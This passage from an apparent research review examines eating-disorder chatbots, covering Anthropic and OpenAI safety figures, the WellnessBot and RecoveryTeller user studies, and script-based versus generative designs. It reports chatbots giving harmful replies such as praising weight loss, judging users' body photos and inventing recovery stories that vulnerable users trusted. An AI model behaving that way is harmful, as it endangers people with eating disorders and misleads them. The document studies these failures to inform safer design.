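Anthropic, which makes Claude, began testing for eating disorders separately from suicide and self-harm with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of that model's safety documentation. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, gave harmless responses to 95.64% of single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, such as requests for unsafe diet targets or ways to hide restricted eating. The previous version, Opus 5, scored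 96.89%. Opus 5.5 did not refuse any of the harmless questions about nutrition, recovery or body image.

Anthropic also reviewed longer conversations and found that Opus 5.5 was less likely than Opus 5 to make unfounded claims about a user's eating, to label someone with a disorder without suggesting a professional assessment, or to introduce personal numbers that could become targets. But it was more likely to judge a user's appearance when they shared a photograph of their body, which JEM cannot do because it has no script for it.

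The results are encouraging, but Anthropic tested its own model, and its examples of risky requests are fairly blatant. Questions like those from the forum, which only hint at an illness, are probably harder. The 95.64% also can't be compared with the forum test's scores of 68% to 83%, because that test gave partial credit for medium-risk answers across seven categories.

Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions, known as a system prompt, on its own website and app. It tells Claude to leave exact numbers out of advice on food and dieting if the user seems to have an eating problem. It also tells Claude to refer users to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline rather than the one NEDA closed. The system prompt reduced the problem with photographs. Developers who build their own chatbot on Claude do not get these instructions automatically, so a future version of JEM that used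 such a model would need its own.

OpenAI's main published figures on mental health do not cover eating disorders. In October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer replies that broke its rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* lists the update's three subjects as psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on AI. ChatGPT may well have become safer on eating disorders since then, but these figures are not evidence of that.

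### Two chatbots that people with eating disorders used for ten days

Choi and colleagues studied how people react to a chatbot's replies, which tests with prepared prompts cannot show. They built WellnessBot, a generative chatbot for people with eating disorders, and gave it to 26 of them for ten days. Each user first wrote a plan listing their triggers, warning signs and preferred coping strategies. When a message contained one of the warning signs, the software retrieved a suitable strategy from the plan, and an OpenAI language model used it to write the reply.

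The users liked WellnessBot. They could talk about things they usually kept private and still feel that they had company. But some of its replies were inappropriate for people with eating disorders, and none of the 26 users questioned them. The researchers had warned users at the start that the chatbot might behave unexpectedly and encouraged them to judge its replies critically. Many trusted it anyway, partly because they did not understand how such software works.

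Two researchers read the conversations every day but planned to intervene only if a reply encouraged self-harm or endangered someone's life, and none did. They left other bad replies, including unsuitable reactions to users who were pleased about losing weight, uncorrected until the interviews afterwards. This was an uncomfortable choice in a study of people who were ill, although it showed how users behave when nobody corrects the chatbot. It is another reason not to take much comfort from the lack of complaints about JEM, since people who cannot recognise a harmful reply will not report it.

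People who have recovered from an eating disorder can make good mentors, but few are available and the work can revive their own symptoms. In a follow-up study, *Collective Voice*, Choi, Yoo and colleagues (2025) therefore instructed a language model to play a mentor who had fully recovered. They based the role on research about real mentors, but the chatbot, RecoveryTeller, had to make up its personal stories. Twenty-six people with eating disorders used RecoveryTeller for ten days and WellnessBot for another ten, with a break of at least four days between them.

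Users felt more emotional support from RecoveryTeller and a stronger bond with it. They did not automatically trust its advice more, and judged the advice by whether it was specific and practical. Many thought the two chatbots suited different situations. The support and bond users felt are in tension with Sharp's view that users find a chatbot's empathy inauthentic, and suggest that at least some people respond to a convincing character even when they know it is software.

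It is unclear whether a chatbot should tell invented recovery stories to people who are ill. A user may take hope from a recovery that never happened, and a stronger bond with the chatbot could make a harmful reply even harder to question. Neither study had a comparison group without a chatbot, so neither can show that the conversations helped anyone recover.

### What written prompts can and cannot show

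Written prompts let researchers control what a chatbot is asked. Wang and colleagues could ask the same question on behalf of a thin user and a heavier one, which would be impossible with real conversations, and nobody who was ill had to read the answers. Prompts are therefore a good way to find weaknesses and compare models.

These tests are a poor way to estimate how often real users come to harm, because the results depend on the prompts researchers choose and on the settings. Wang and colleagues told the models to stay within 150 words, which left less room for both dangerous detail and careful explanation. An app may also add a system prompt, and companies change their models often.

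Most prompts also test only one reply. Schlosser says advice tends to get worse as a conversation goes on, so tests of single replies may make chatbots look safer than they are. Wang and colleagues tried using software to play the user in longer conversations, but the software kept steering them away from the original question. mpathic avoids that problem by using clinicians, which costs much more.

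Few tests compare a chatbot's answers with what a person would otherwise have read. Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) did so in *Generative AI for eating disorders*. They collected 3,634 posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit, with 22,359 human responses, and had four AI models answer the same posts. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the AI replies reinforced disordered behaviour or missed emotional cues. Human strangers give bad advice too, so the useful comparison is how often each does so.

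### Fixed scripts, free generation or a hybrid

Sharp and colleagues have suggested a hybrid of fixed rules and a language model as one option for a future JEM. Fixed scripts, which experts can check in advance, have the better record in eating disorder trials, mainly because of the original Tessa and ED ESSI. Their weakness is that people get bored or frustrated, and the scripts can't help them if they stop using the chatbot. Choi and colleagues cite earlier users who complained of robotic replies, too few options and little new information.

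A generative chatbot can respond to what a person has written, and people seem willing to talk to one for much longer. Therabot's trial results were good, but staff were there to correct bad advice. The evidence for chatbots without such supervision is much less favourable. In *From Skepticism to Support*, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025) distinguish general-purpose AI, which they say often produces harmful content on eating disorders, from specialised systems developed by experts. The distinction is sensible, but Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped to create Tessa, has an interest in drawing it. WellnessBot's replies also went wrong, even though it was a specialised system.

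A hybrid could offer the flexibility of a language model within limits that experts set. Its safety depends on where those limits apply. The makers could send any message about food, weight or a crisis to a fixed script and let the model handle everything else. This would keep the model away from the most dangerous subjects if the software recognised them, but the forum questions show how indirectly people can raise them.

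Developers could instead let the model write about anything and have another program check each reply before the user sees it. In the forum test, Claude's grades were more lenient than the clinician's 18% of the time, which suggests that a similar checker would probably let some risky replies through, though it would still be better than no check.

Limiting what goes into a model is not enough to prevent harmful replies. Cass restricted Tessa's generative component to authoritative sources, and WellnessBot's makers reviewed every user's plan for unsafe goals. Both chatbots still gave harmful replies, because a model can turn good material into advice that is wrong for a particular user.

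The most cautious hybrid would use a language model only to interpret the user's message and choose a reply from a set approved by experts. ChatGPT's results on the written cases suggest that language models are good at recognising a described eating disorder when asked to look for one. The failures in the forum test were in answers that the models wrote. For JEM, this hybrid would mean replacing Dialogflow's matching and keeping the scripts. Users would still sometimes get the wrong script, and nobody has tested whether this would happen less often than it does now.
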